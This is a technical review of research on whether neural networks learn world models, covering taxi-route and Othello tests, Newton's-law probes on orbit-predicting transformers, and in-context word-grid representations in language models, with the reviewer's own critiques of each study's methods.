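Checking every continuation would take too long, so Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 complete continuations after one route and checked whether the network accepted them after the other. The pair of routes failed if the network rejected even one turn.

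| Training routes | Next turn legal | Probe for current intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The network trained on random walks told different corners apart almost perfectly but failed half of the compression tests. It passed every test when the researchers compared only the next turn, so its failures came from later turns in the continuations.

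### Impossible streets

To visualise the errors, Vafa and colleagues generated routes between 6,400 random pairs of intersections and tried to draw a map that fitted the routes. They used real streets wherever they could. When a route included a turn with no matching street, they added a street of up to half a mile, choosing the one that allowed as many of the following turns as possible. For the random-walk network, the resulting map had streets that were labelled north-west but ran east, and others that would need flyovers.

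The researchers also randomly changed turns in routes from the true map, at the network's error rate. The map reconstructed from these routes looked much closer to Manhattan, so they concluded that the network had not learned the right map and made a few errors. But this comparison rules out only isolated errors. A network with the right map might lose its place and give several turns that suited the wrong corner, which could also produce strange streets.

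### Forced detours

The next test was whether the networks could recover from detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, a random legal turn replaced the network's choice. The destination always remained reachable within 100 moves. The table gives the share of valid routes.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% of turns | 50% of turns | 75% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
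| Shortest paths | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The shortest routes average about 38 turns, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, roughly a third of them would include at least one. The shortest-path network's success rate fell by almost that much, which suggests that a single detour usually ruined a route. The random-walk network was far more robust to detours, though its success rate fell to 51% when the researchers replaced 75% of its turns with the legal turn to which it assigned the lowest probability.

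A forced turn is an intervention because it doesn't depend on where the driver wants to go. In the shortest-path data, every turn depends on the destination. On the four-corner map, a driver at C heading for A always goes west, so the data contain no example of what that driver should do after going north instead. Random walks contain many turns like that northward one. They resemble the experiment in which a coin toss sets the barometer's needle, because their turns are chosen without regard to a destination.

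The random-walk network was also larger than the shortest-path network and trained on more data, but these advantages probably don't explain its success. The noisy-path network did no better than the small shortest-path network, even though it had as many parameters as the random-walk network (1.5 billion) and processed more tokens in training (about 8.4 billion over five passes through its data, compared with 4.7 billion).

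### Detours in Othello

Vafa and colleagues ran the same tests on two of the Othello networks from the study by Li, Hopkins and colleagues. For the detours, they replaced a network's move with another legal one.

| Training games | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid games, no detours | Valid games, 10% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Championship | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 100% | 5% |
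| Random legal moves | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 100% | 97% |

The network trained on random games also produced valid games 97% of the time when half of the moves were the legal moves to which it gave the lowest probability. This is good evidence that it tracks the board through a wide range of games, whatever local rules it uses to do so. But games with random detours are much like its training games. Even its least likely legal move may not be unusual, since a network trained on random moves should give all legal moves about the same probability. The detours therefore don't specifically test positions in which several of its local rules fail together.

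In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) look for failures more directly by constructing valid chess games intended to make a network predict an illegal move.

### The threshold and the needs of a planner

The scores depend on the probability threshold above which a turn counts as accepted. Changing this threshold for the random-walk network in Manhattan gave these results, which come from a smaller sample than the main table.

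| Threshold | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.0001 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

Vafa and colleagues conclude that every network has an incoherent world model at every threshold. This is convincing for the two shortest-path networks, whose distinction recall never exceeded 0.34, but less so for the random-walk network, which did fairly well on all three measures at a threshold of 0.0001.

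Another objection is that a route planner may not need a full map. A network trained to find the shortest route need not give any probability to streets that lead elsewhere. The distinction test is therefore unfair to it, since even a perfect planner would reject many of the legal continuations that separate two corners. But a perfect planner should pass the compression test, because the best way from a corner to a destination is the same however the driver reached that corner, unless two routes tie. The shortest-path network's compression score of 0.10 is therefore a failure even for a route planner, and so is its performance after detours.

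The essay *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* suggests specifying which questions a world model should be able to answer, how easily, and how well it should let a system adapt to new situations. By that approach, a network's model might be adequate for giving directions on an ordinary day but not when roads are closed.

### A good map and a lost driver

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas concluded from the random-walk network's activations that it does have an accurate map. For each intersection, they averaged the activations from routes that had reached it, then subtracted the average over all intersections. For 99.6% of intersections, the resulting vectors were enough to identify the route's current location at least 90% of the time.

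The researchers also tested whether the network uses these directions. If the taxi is at a corner just south of its destination, the next turn should be north. If the network uses the directions, replacing that corner's direction with the one for a corner just west of the destination should make it choose east. In 200 such cases, the network chose the turn that suited the new corner 93% of the time, compared with 0% without the edit and 8% when the researchers used the directions for random intersections instead.

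The evidence that the network represents the streets between intersections is good but less complete. Probes predicted where each legal turn would lead with 89% accuracy, even at intersections left out of the probes' training. When Beckmann and colleagues inserted an intersection's direction into the network and gave it a turn, the direction for the correct next intersection grew more than any other in 77% of cases.

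They attribute the failures to the network losing track of which intersection it is at. The network has to represent 4,516 intersections with 1,600 numbers, so the directions that represent them overlap, and activating one partly activates others. The true intersection usually has the strongest signal. But if that signal weakens, another intersection's signal can become stronger, and the network may choose a turn that is legal only at that other intersection. Intersections with the same exits tend to have similar directions, so many of these mix-ups still lead to legal turns.

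The signal weakens most when a route has already taken at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its destination. These situations made up 0.1% of all situations in ordinary routes. In routes like those used to reconstruct the map, they made up 5.4% of situations but accounted for 57% of the illegal turns.

The compression score also falls when the network loses track of its position. Beckmann and colleagues found 94 pairs of routes that failed the test even though the network's activations correctly identified the shared intersection after both routes. When they kept the routes fixed and moved the destination further away, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17. Longer continuations give the network more chances to make an error, which matters even when errors are rare. If 30 continuations have 50 turns each, and each turn has an independent 0.05% chance of falling below the threshold,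 only 47% of pairs will pass.

As a final check, the researchers added the correct intersection's direction after every move. The share of routes without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. The success rate when detours used the least likely turns rose from 63% to 72%, and compression rose from 0.52 to 0.69. These gains support their explanation, but the network still failed many of the tests even with its position supplied, so losing track of its position may not be the only cause.

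Their defence doesn't apply to the other two networks. The same method reliably identified the current intersection for only 13% of intersections in the shortest-path network and 17% in the noisy-path network. A trained probe reached 92% accuracy on the shortest-path network, but editing the activations along the probe's directions produced the predicted turn only 21% of the time. Both networks did represent the compass direction of the destination and used it to choose turns, but they don't seem to have learned a usable map of the streets.

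### Different training

Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trained a smaller network on the random walks for six passes through the data instead of one. It scored 0.65 for compression and produced 85% valid routes when random detours replaced 75% of its turns. They then trained another network that also had to make its next activations predictable from its current ones and the next turn, which encourages a network to keep the information it needs about the past in its current state. This network scored 0.71 for compression and produced 95% valid routes with the same rate of detours.

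However, Teoh and colleagues tested only destinations up to 50 moves away, whereas Vafa and colleagues allowed up to 100. When Beckmann and colleagues ran both new networks through the original compression test, the networks scored 0.52 and 0.56, little or no better than the original network, but they made fewer illegal turns and coped better with detours.

Training a network to predict several turns ahead can also help, but it can teach the network false shortcuts. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained a tiny model on two paths, A to C to E and B to D to E. When the model had to predict two steps ahead, it also strengthened a link from A to D, which never appeared in the data, because C and D both lead to E. To discourage such shortcuts, they tied the predictions to the network's actual later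 activations, and report better compression and robustness on the Manhattan routes.

### Seating puzzles for language models

All of these networks learned a single task, so their failures may not apply to large language models. Vafa and colleagues also tested eight language models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3, on puzzles about three people in three seats. In these puzzles, a state is the set of seating arrangements that fit all the statements so far. "Person A is in seat 1" and "Person B is in seat 2" together leave only one possible arrangement, and so do other combinations of statements.

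GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution. But its compression score was only 0.21, because it often labeled the same further statement possible after one set of clues and impossible after an equivalent set. The other models scored between 0.08 and 0.53.

These scores are also hard to interpret because the test is strict. The researchers tried five further statements for each pair of clues, and the pair failed if the model's judgements disagreed on any of them. If a model judged each statement correctly 84% of the time, with independent errors, its two judgements of a statement would agree 73% of the time, but they would agree on all five statements only 21% of the time. GPT-4's score could therefore come from scattered mistakes in reasoning. To show that GPT-4 treats equivalent clues as different states, researchers would have to find that the same pairs repeatedly produce the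 same disagreements.

*Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) later applied the idea to activations, measuring compression as the overlap between the sets of units that two prompts activate. If each prompt activates ten units and they share eight, the overlap is 8 out of 12 distinct units, or 0.67. This measure could reveal a shared representation even when the outputs differ, but it doesn't show that the network uses the shared units to track the state.

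The original tests also need a complete set of states and rules to compare the network with. Researchers have one for a street map or a board game, but not for most of what language models write about. The tests don't apply directly to planets either, because planets' positions vary continuously. The same group later used fine-tuning to study what a network had learned about orbits.

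## Planetary orbits and the law of gravity

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move around the sun in ellipses, which let astronomers predict a planet's position accurately. Isaac Newton later derived those ellipses from laws about mass, force and motion that also apply to many problems besides orbits. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network trained only to predict orbits would also learn Newton's laws.

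### Accurate orbits and meaningless forces

The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems with one to ten planets each and recorded the planets' positions at intervals of a week or six months. A transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict the next positions from the earlier ones. Its R² on new solar systems was above 0.9999. A high R² is easy to reach here because planets usually move only a little between observations. Repeating a planet's last position would account for more than 99.8% of the variation around the average position in its orbit. But the transformer's mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating the last position, and the transformer could also generate long orbits accurately.

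Newton's law gives the force between a planet of mass m₁ and a sun of mass m₂ at distance r:

F = G × m₁m₂ / r²,

where G is a constant. If the network had learned this law, it should need only a few examples to predict forces. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it (trained it further on a new task) on the orbits of our own solar system, with the correct force given for 1% of the observations. Its predictions for the remaining observations were poor.

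They then fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in a set of 10,000 simulated solar systems, and applied symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They ran the search on five samples of the network's predictions, which they call galaxies. None of the formulas was Newton's. For the second galaxy, the search returned

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)).

According to this formula, the force on a planet would be the same at any distance from its sun. Three of the five formulas leave out distance. As a check, the researchers predicted each force from the two most similar examples, using the true masses, positions and velocities. The search recovered Newton's law from those predictions in all five samples.

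Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network extrapolates as if it constructed a different law for each sample. However, all five samples came from the same fine-tuned network. If no short formula fits a network's predictions well, the search will return whichever formula fits the sample least badly, and that formula will vary from sample to sample. The results are good evidence that the network's force predictions follow no simple law, but weaker evidence that they follow several different laws.

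### The inductive bias probe

Force is one of the quantities that depend on the state of a solar system. The study's main method, the inductive bias probe, tests many such quantities at once. It reveals a network's inductive bias by examining how the network extrapolates from a few examples. A network that has learned the Othello board, for instance, should treat two lists of moves alike if they lead to the same board, whatever new task it is learning.

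For a domain with a limited number of states, the probe works like this:

1. Choose the states that the network is supposed to have learned, such as Othello boards.
2. Give each state a random label, 0 or 1, and make a dataset of 100 inputs with the labels of their states.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the network on this dataset.
4. Record the copy's predictions for other inputs.
5. Do this for 100 datasets with different random labels, then compare the predictions for pairs of inputs.

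The probe doesn't measure accuracy, because a state that is missing from the dataset has no correct label. Instead, it produces two scores, R-IB for respecting state and D-IB for distinguishing state:

R-IB = how often predictions agree for two inputs in the same state

D-IB = 1 − how often predictions agree for two inputs in different states.

Suppose inputs a and b lead to state 1, while c and d lead to state 2. For each way of labelling the two states, the table shows the predictions of a network that treats b as if it led to state 2.

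| Label of state 1 | Label of state 2 | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The predictions for a and b agree in two of the four rows, and those for c and d agree in all four, so R-IB is 6/8, or 0.75. For the pairs in different states, a agrees with c and with d in two rows each, and b agrees with c and with d in all four. That makes 12 agreements out of 16 comparisons, so D-IB is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25.

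A network that followed the states exactly would have an R-IB of 1 but a D-IB of 0.5, because two random labels agree half the time. Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The simplest rescaling would give the network in the table 0.5 on each.

A network needs to do well on both R-IB and D-IB, as with the compression and distinction tests on the Manhattan networks. One that always predicts 0 has a perfect R-IB, and one that guesses at random for every input has a rescaled R-IB of 0 but a perfect D-IB. The Manhattan tests measure what a network already predicts, whereas this probe measures what it learns with further training.

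The states of a solar system vary continuously, so the researchers changed the method for orbits. The new tasks were random linear functions of the masses, positions and velocities. For each pair of inputs, they measured how similar the network's predictions were, and did the same for a simple model given the true state. The two measures often differed, with the network making similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in very similar states.

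### Othello boards and positions on a line

Vafa and colleagues also applied the probe to Othello and to a much simpler task, in which an agent on a line of up to five positions can step left, step right or stay put. They compared a transformer with four kinds of network that read a sequence one token at a time and update a running summary of it. After pretraining, every network's most probable next move was legal at least 99% of the time in Othello and every time on the line.

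The table gives the rescaled scores for networks without pretraining, followed by the scores for networks that had first learned to predict moves.

| Network | R-IB, line of five | D-IB, line of five | R-IB, Othello | D-IB, Othello |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.268 → 0.483 | 0.742 → 0.677 | 0.708 → 0.703 | 0.843 → 0.624 |
| RNN | 0.346 → 0.574 | 0.749 → 0.803 | 0.228 → 0.632 | 0.990 → 0.797 |
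| LSTM | 0.456 → 0.782 | 0.718 → 0.921 | 0.438 → 0.563 | 0.681 → 0.610 |
| Mamba | 0.260 → 0.571 | 0.771 → 0.866 | 0.303 → 0.682 | 0.929 → 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.244 → 0.617 | 0.785 → 0.864 | 0.468 → 0.653 | 0.896 → 0.694 |

On the line, pretraining raised both scores for every network except the transformer, whose D-IB fell slightly. Scores were high for lines of two positions and dropped for longer lines.

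In Othello, pretraining lowered D-IB for all five networks. This is not a bad sign for the RNN, because its scores without pretraining (R-IB 0.228, D-IB 0.990) are close to those of random guessing, and any real pattern in its predictions would lower D-IB. That explanation does not apply to the transformer. Pretraining did not change its R-IB and made it worse at telling boards apart.

A network could represent the board well and still do badly on this test, so the result may not conflict with the success of probes and edits on Othello-GPT. Othello-GPT has separate directions for separate squares. If fine-tuning builds on those directions, two boards that differ by one disc will mostly get the same prediction. That would be sensible for most questions people ask about a board, but the test gives the two boards unrelated labels and counts matching predictions as a failure to distinguish them.

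The test also used a narrow sample of boards. Two random Othello games almost never reach the same board unless they contain the same moves in a different order, so a network could score highly just by recognising reordered lists of moves. To prevent this, the researchers used 210 ten-move openings that all lead to one board, together with the shorter sequences within them. The scores therefore don't measure how well the network handles boards late in the game.

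### Boards with the same legal moves

Vafa and colleagues propose that the networks group together states with the same legal next moves. Two Othello boards can differ in several discs but allow the same moves, so distinguishing them is less useful for predicting moves, which is what the network is trained to do. To test this, they calculated D-IB separately for pairs of boards with the same legal moves and pairs with different ones. The transformer scored 0.458 when the legal moves were the same and 0.625 when they differed. The other four networks also distinguished boards less well when the legal moves were the same.

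In another experiment, they fine-tuned a network to output the whole board. Even when the network got some discs wrong, its board often had exactly the same legal moves as the real one.

The comparison of D-IB scores may be flawed, because states with the same legal moves may also be more alike in other ways. On the line, all three moves are legal at positions 2, 3 and 4, and pairs of these positions are 1.3 steps apart on average, compared with 2.3 for the other pairs. A network that tended to confuse nearby positions would therefore produce the same result. Comparing only pairs that are equally far apart would distinguish the two explanations. For boards, pairs could be matched on the number of discs that differ.

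### Do the scores predict transfer?

Labelling boards at random is an artificial task, so the researchers also tested the transformer on three questions that are more natural to ask about an Othello board. The table shows how often it answered correctly with and without pretraining on moves.

| Question | Without pretraining | With pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Are there more black discs or white ones? | 75.4% | 95.6% |
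| Does Black have more discs in the top half or the bottom half? | 85.5% | 96.5% |
| Does Black have more discs along the edges? | 96.7% | 99.6% |

Pretraining helped all five networks on all three questions, so what a network learns by predicting Othello moves carries over to new questions about the board, at least when the network can train on them.

Vafa and colleagues report that networks with better probe scores transferred better. They combined the two scores into a ratio, R-IB / (1 − D-IB), and found correlations of 0.46 to 0.97 with performance on the three questions. However, they give only the size of each correlation, not its sign. Recalculating the correlations with accuracy from the published scores gives values of about the same size, but negative, so networks with a higher ratio were less accurate. Pretraining the transformer, for example, lowered its ratio from 4.5 to 1.9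 and raised its accuracy on every question. The RNN without pretraining had by far the highest ratio, about 23, and was among the least accurate networks. The correlations remain negative without it.

R-IB alone correlates positively with accuracy, at roughly 0.5 to 0.8 across the ten networks, but this may only be because pretraining usually improves both. The published ratio still does not support the claim that the probe predicts transfer.

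### What an orbit reveals about mass

A more basic objection to the force experiments is that force depends on the planet's mass, and the positions in these simulations contain almost no information about that mass. Dividing the force on a planet, Gm₁m₂/r², by the planet's mass, m₁, gives its acceleration, Gm₂/r², which does not depend on m₁. A heavy planet and a light one that start in the same place with the same velocity therefore follow practically the same orbit.

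A planet's mass can be inferred from its pull on other planets or on its sun, but the simulation omits the pull between planets, and the suns barely move. The simulated planets range from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻³ times the mass of our sun, so two planets could have almost identical trajectories while the force on one is 10,000 times the force on the other. No network could determine the correct force from the positions alone. The comparison method that recovered Newton's law had the true masses as inputs, so its success doesn't show that a network could have inferred them.

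Several of the experiments avoid at least part of this problem. For our own solar system, Vafa and colleagues scaled the forces in each orbit so that the largest had a length of 1. The masses then cancel, and the strength of the force is

(shortest distance from the sun / current distance)².

When a planet is twice as far from the sun as at its closest point, the correct answer is 0.25, regardless of the planet's mass. The network needed only distances and directions to answer correctly, but it still did poorly.

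For the 10,000 simulated systems, the researchers added two known forces from each test system to the training data. One known force is enough to work out all the others in a system. For example, if the force is 8 at distance 1, it must be 2 at distance 2. However, the network had to learn this information for 1,000 test systems by changing its weights, which is harder than putting a number into a formula.

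The best answer to the objection is an experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass. Both bodies then move noticeably around their common centre of mass, the lighter one in a larger orbit. If one body is always twice as far from the centre as the other, it has half the mass. The size and period of the orbits give the total mass, so the positions over time determine both masses. A transformer trained on 10 million such pairs still did badly on the probe, and symbolic regression on its force predictions gave F ∝ m₁/eʳ. Missing information about mass can't explain this failure, though it may have made the main results look worse.

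### Could fine-tuning miss what the network knows?

Fine-tuning can also fail to use information that the network already has. Suppose one activation, u, is always a tenth of the force, and another, v, is an unrelated quantity that happens to equal the force on the few training examples. A new output layer starts with weights of zero on both. Each correction changes a weight in proportion to its activation, so the weight on v grows ten times as fast as the weight on u. By the time the output fits the examples, 99% of the output comes from v. On a new input where v is zero, the network will predict only 1% of the true force, even though a linear probe trained on enough examples could recover the force perfectly from u.

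When Vafa and colleagues increased fine-tuning for Othello from 50 to 500 steps, the transformer's scores hardly changed, so stopping too early was probably not the problem. Increasing the number of examples from 10 to 500 had a much larger effect, lowering R-IB from 0.86 to 0.58 and raising D-IB from 0.36 to 0.85. The scores depend on the training procedure as well as on what the network has learned.

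The researchers chose not to look for the force in the network's activations. They argue that a large network's internals are hard to understand, that understanding them may not show how the network behaves on new data, and that people use such networks by adapting them to new tasks. These are good reasons to test transfer directly. But because the researchers didn't examine the activations, their results can't distinguish a network that hasn't learned Newton's law from one that has learned it but doesn't apply it to the new task.

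An appendix describes a small test of three language models from 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose training text certainly included Newton's law. The prompt described a planet orbiting a sun and listed 450 positions, with the strength of the force at ten of them. It called these values "outcomes" and did not mention force. The models had to fill in the missing values for five solar systems. Most of their predictions were poor, and symbolic regression again failed to find Newton's law.

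The models therefore either failed to recognise that a law they could presumably state applied here, or failed to carry out the calculation reliably over hundreds of values. The test was too small to tell which. A success would also have been hard to interpret, because in the paper's example prompt the planet's distance from the sun differs by only about 5% between the first and last positions. A smooth curve through the known values could have given good answers without any law.

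### From Kepler to Newton

Building some physics into a network can help. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which a network with Newton's laws of motion built into its design recovered the law of gravity from orbital data. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that an ordinary transformer needs much less help. They trace the original failure to three choices in the network's setup.

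Liu and colleagues argue that the network failed to find the force partly because of how it received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token. Each token's embedding starts out random, so the network has to learn from data which bins are next to each other. Liu and colleagues fitted a linear probe to the released network's embeddings and recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86. When they used the embeddings to plot a circular orbit, it appeared as four fuzzy clumps. They argue that a network that represents positions this poorly can't calculate distances well enough to find the force.

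Their probe may understate the map's accuracy. Liu and colleagues accept that the network could store positions in a non-linear form, and the probe read only the embeddings. The network's predictions were extremely accurate, so its later layers presumably represent position more precisely than the probe's results suggest.

In smaller experiments with a point moving back and forth along a line, they measured how the map depends on the number of bins V and the number of training tokens D:

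1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15.

By this formula, a network with ten times as many bins needs about 14 times as much data to learn an equally good map. The simplest solution is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead of bins.

Vafa and colleagues had tried representing positions as ordinary numbers instead of bins and found that it worked worse. Liu and colleagues explain why. When a network predicts a long orbit, it uses its own earlier predictions as input, so small errors build up until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away. They added random noise to the input positions during training, which made the network better at handling such errors. With the right amount of noise, ordinary numbers gave better predictions than bins at every dataset size they tried.

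The resulting network predicted orbits well, but it did so as Kepler did, by fitting an ellipse to past positions. When the network was given 100 earlier positions, linear probes recovered the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998, compared with about 0.9 for the force. The last change limited the network's input to the two latest positions. Probes then recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999, and the ellipse with only about 0.9. Networks given more positions still made better long-range predictions.

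### Why two positions bring out the force

A planet with no force on it would keep moving in a straight line at the same speed. Over a short time step, then, the next position is roughly

2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)².

In Liu and colleagues' simulation, the time step is 0.2 and the sun's pull produces an acceleration of 1/r². Suppose a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 moves from (0.98, −0.20) to (1, 0) in one step. Continuing in a straight line would take it to (1.02, 0.20). At radius 1 the acceleration is 1, which shifts the planet 1 × 0.2² = 0.04 towards the sun. The predicted position is therefore (0.98, 0.20), which matches the true orbit to two decimal places. A network given only two positions can't fit an ellipse to a long stretch of the orbit, so it has to compute this correction.

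But this also makes the successful probe less surprising. Rearranging the formula gives the acceleration as a weighted sum of the previous, current and next positions. The network receives the previous and current positions and has to predict the next, so a linear probe could approximately recover the force from any network that does the task well. Such a representation would hardly count as emergent by the definition in the second section. The approximation fails for planets that pass very close to the sun, where they move a long way in one time step, so this explanation may not account for the whole result.

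The method also relies on every sun having the same mass, as in Liu and colleagues' simulation. If the sun in the example were twice as heavy, the same two positions would lead to (0.94, 0.20) instead of (0.98, 0.20). In the original data, the suns ranged from 0.5 to 5 times the mass of our own, so the network would need at least a third position to infer how strongly the sun pulls. The planets' masses don't vary either, so the "force" in this network is really an acceleration. These simplifications make it impossible to tell whether the same changes would have fixed the original network.

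Liu and colleagues did not test transfer either, though they speculate that a network that has learned the mechanism could handle situations quite unlike its training data. They did not fine-tune their networks to predict forces, run the inductive bias probe on them or change the sun's pull to see whether the networks could adapt. They also did not intervene on the activations, so they showed that the force can be decoded but not that the network uses it. If the network uses the force, doubling its represented value in the example above should move the prediction from (0.98, 0.20) to (0.94, 0.20).

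## Word grids learned from a prompt

The networks that played Othello, followed taxi routes and predicted orbits learned about their domains in training, which changed their weights. A language model can also learn from its prompt while its weights stay fixed. If researchers make up a new arrangement and describe it in the prompt, the model can't have memorised it, so they can watch a representation form and then test how the model uses it.

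### A hidden grid

Park, Lee and colleagues (*ICLR*, 2025) placed 16 common words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", at random on a 4-by-4 grid. They generated a random walk that moved at each step to the word above, below, left or right, and gave the language model Llama 3.1 8B the list of words visited. The prompt didn't mention a grid. The model's task was to continue the list with a neighbour of the last word on the grid.

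The researchers averaged each word's activations over the latest 50 words of the prompt and plotted the averages along the two directions in which they varied most. With a long enough prompt, the plot looked like the hidden grid. They call this in-context learning of representations. The effect is limited when the words already have a strong order. When the researchers put the days of the week on a ring in scrambled order, the usual weekly order still dominated the plot, and the new order appeared only in the third and fourth directions.

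The model's predictions also improved with longer prompts. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) found the same in a similar task, where the gap between the scores for neighbours and non-neighbours widened as the prompt grew from 64 to 1,024 tokens.

### Measuring the match on four words

Park and colleagues used Dirichlet energy to measure how well the activations match the grid. It is the sum of the squared distances between the representations of neighbouring words. This sum would be zero if every word had the same representation, so Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, divide it by the same sum over all pairs of words. They also use distance correlation, which compares the distance between two words' representations with the number of steps between the words on the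 grid. A good match has low energy and high correlation.

Take a 2-by-2 grid with "apple" and "sand" in the top row and "math" and "box" below them. Suppose one model places the four words at the corners of a square in the right order, and another swaps "sand" and "box".

| Pair | Steps on the grid | Squared distance, right order | Squared distance, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| apple, sand | 1 | 1 | 2 |
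| apple, math | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| sand, box | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| math, box | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| apple, box | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| sand, math | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The squared distances add up to 8 in both models. The four neighbouring pairs contribute 4 in the first model and 6 in the second, so the energies are 0.5 and 0.75, respectively. The distance correlation over the six pairs is 1 in the first model and −0.5 in the second.

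In Llama, the energy reached its minimum shortly before the predictions began to improve quickly. Park and colleagues concluded that the model learns the structure first, which allows it to make valid predictions. In a small intervention, they also moved the last word's activation to another word's position on the plot. The model's most probable next word was then a neighbour of that other word 57% of the time, compared with 17% without the move. Moving the activation along a third direction as well raised the figure to 68%.

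### A grid as a by-product

The 2026 blog post *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* gives a simpler explanation for both the predictions and the plot. An induction circuit consists of two types of attention head that together copy earlier sequences. Previous-token heads add information about each word to the position after it. Induction heads use this information to find what followed the current word earlier in the text. If "apple bird" has occurred, the circuit raises the probability of "bird" the next time "apple" appears. Consecutive words in a random walk are neighbours on the grid, so copying gives valid predictions without a map of the grid.

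In the post's experiments, Llama gave valid next words a total probability of about 0.90 after about a thousand tokens. Ablating the 32 strongest induction heads reduced this to about 0.40, and ablating the 32 strongest previous-token heads reduced it to about 0.30. With 32 other heads chosen at random ablated, it was still about 0.85. The grid in the plot broke up without the previous-token heads but remained visible without the induction heads, so a grid-like arrangement is not enough for good predictions.

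The four-word grid shows how previous-token heads could produce the arrangement. Suppose the words start with unrelated representations, each at a squared distance of 2 from every other. The energy is then 8/12, or about 0.67. In a random walk, the word before "apple" is always "sand" or "math", so over many visits a previous-token head adds roughly the average of those two to "apple". Doing this for all four words reduces the squared distance between neighbours to 1 and leaves the distance between opposite corners unchanged. The energy falls to 0.5, and the words form a square. In the post's version with 16 random lists of numbers, one round of this mixing was enough to make the 4-by-4 grid appear.

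Park and colleagues considered copying but rejected it, because accuracy did not rise as it would if the model could copy a word after seeing it once or twice. This doesn't rule out a copying circuit that needs more repetitions. The results of their intervention also fit both accounts, since moving the activation for "apple" towards "math" may lead an induction head to copy what followed "math". But the post's account doesn't yet explain why the grid takes so long to appear when previous-token heads work from the start of the prompt.

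### Using the grid after a delay

If the grid is a by-product, a model should have trouble using it for tasks that copying can't solve. Lepori and colleagues tested this with open models: three sizes of Gemma 3 (4, 12 and 27 billion parameters) and OLMo-2 13B. They call a representation "deployable" in a context if the model uses it there, and "flexibly deployable" if the model also uses it outside the context that produced it.

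In their first test, the model has to name a valid next word. In the immediate version, the walk is the start of the model's own reply, so the model only has to continue it. In the delayed version, the walk is in the user's message, and several formatting tokens separate it from the reply. The researchers used 4-by-4 and 5-by-5 grids and lines of 16 and 25 words. For the lines, the prompt listed random pairs of neighbours.

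The models reliably gave valid words in the immediate version but struggled to do so in the delayed one. The energy and the distance correlation were about equally good in both versions, though slightly better in the delayed one. Prompts of 1,500 words or pairs did not help.

Worse representations therefore can't explain the drop. But the models may not have been using the grid in the immediate version, because an induction circuit could do that task alone. In the delayed version, the latest token is a formatting marker, so the model has to retrieve the last word of the walk before it can look up what followed that word earlier. The drop may show that this copying is fragile. Either way, the models had an equally good grid in the delayed version, and it did not prevent the drop.

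### Two steps down

Lepori and colleagues call the second test adaptive world modeling. After the walk, the prompt gives examples of a rule without stating it in words, and the model must apply the rule to a new word. For example, if a column reads "apple, bird, math, sand" from top to bottom, the rule "two steps down" turns "apple" into "math" and "bird" into "sand".

The open models did poorly overall. Their best grid results were about 40%, for one and two steps down on the 4-by-4 grid.

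Even that is close to guessing. For the one-step rule, a model can ignore the examples and name any word that appeared next to the new word in the walk. Twelve words on the 4-by-4 grid have another word below them. Two of these have two neighbours, six have three and four have four, so a random neighbour is correct with probability

(2 × 1/2 + 6 × 1/3 + 4 × 1/4) / 12 = 1/3.

Words two steps apart never appear side by side in the walk, so this trick fails for the two-step rule. But the two-step rule on this grid has eight pairs of input and answer, which together use each of the 16 words once. The prompt shows six of the pairs, so ruling out those 12 words and the new word leaves three possible answers. A model that guessed randomly among these three would also be right a third of the time.

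To test whether the models had failed to learn the rule, Lepori and colleagues kept the examples and added each word's coordinates to the prompt. Some models then scored over 75% on the 4-by-4 grid with both rules. These models could therefore learn the rules from the examples, so their difficulty must lie in inferring the grid from the walk or in using it.

The control doesn't distinguish between those two possibilities. With written coordinates, a model can find the answer by adding 2 to a number, but the activations may not encode position in such a simple form. The two measures also mainly test whether nearby words have similar representations, but the rule depends on direction. In a distorted map, neighbours could still be close together while "down" pointed a different way in each column.

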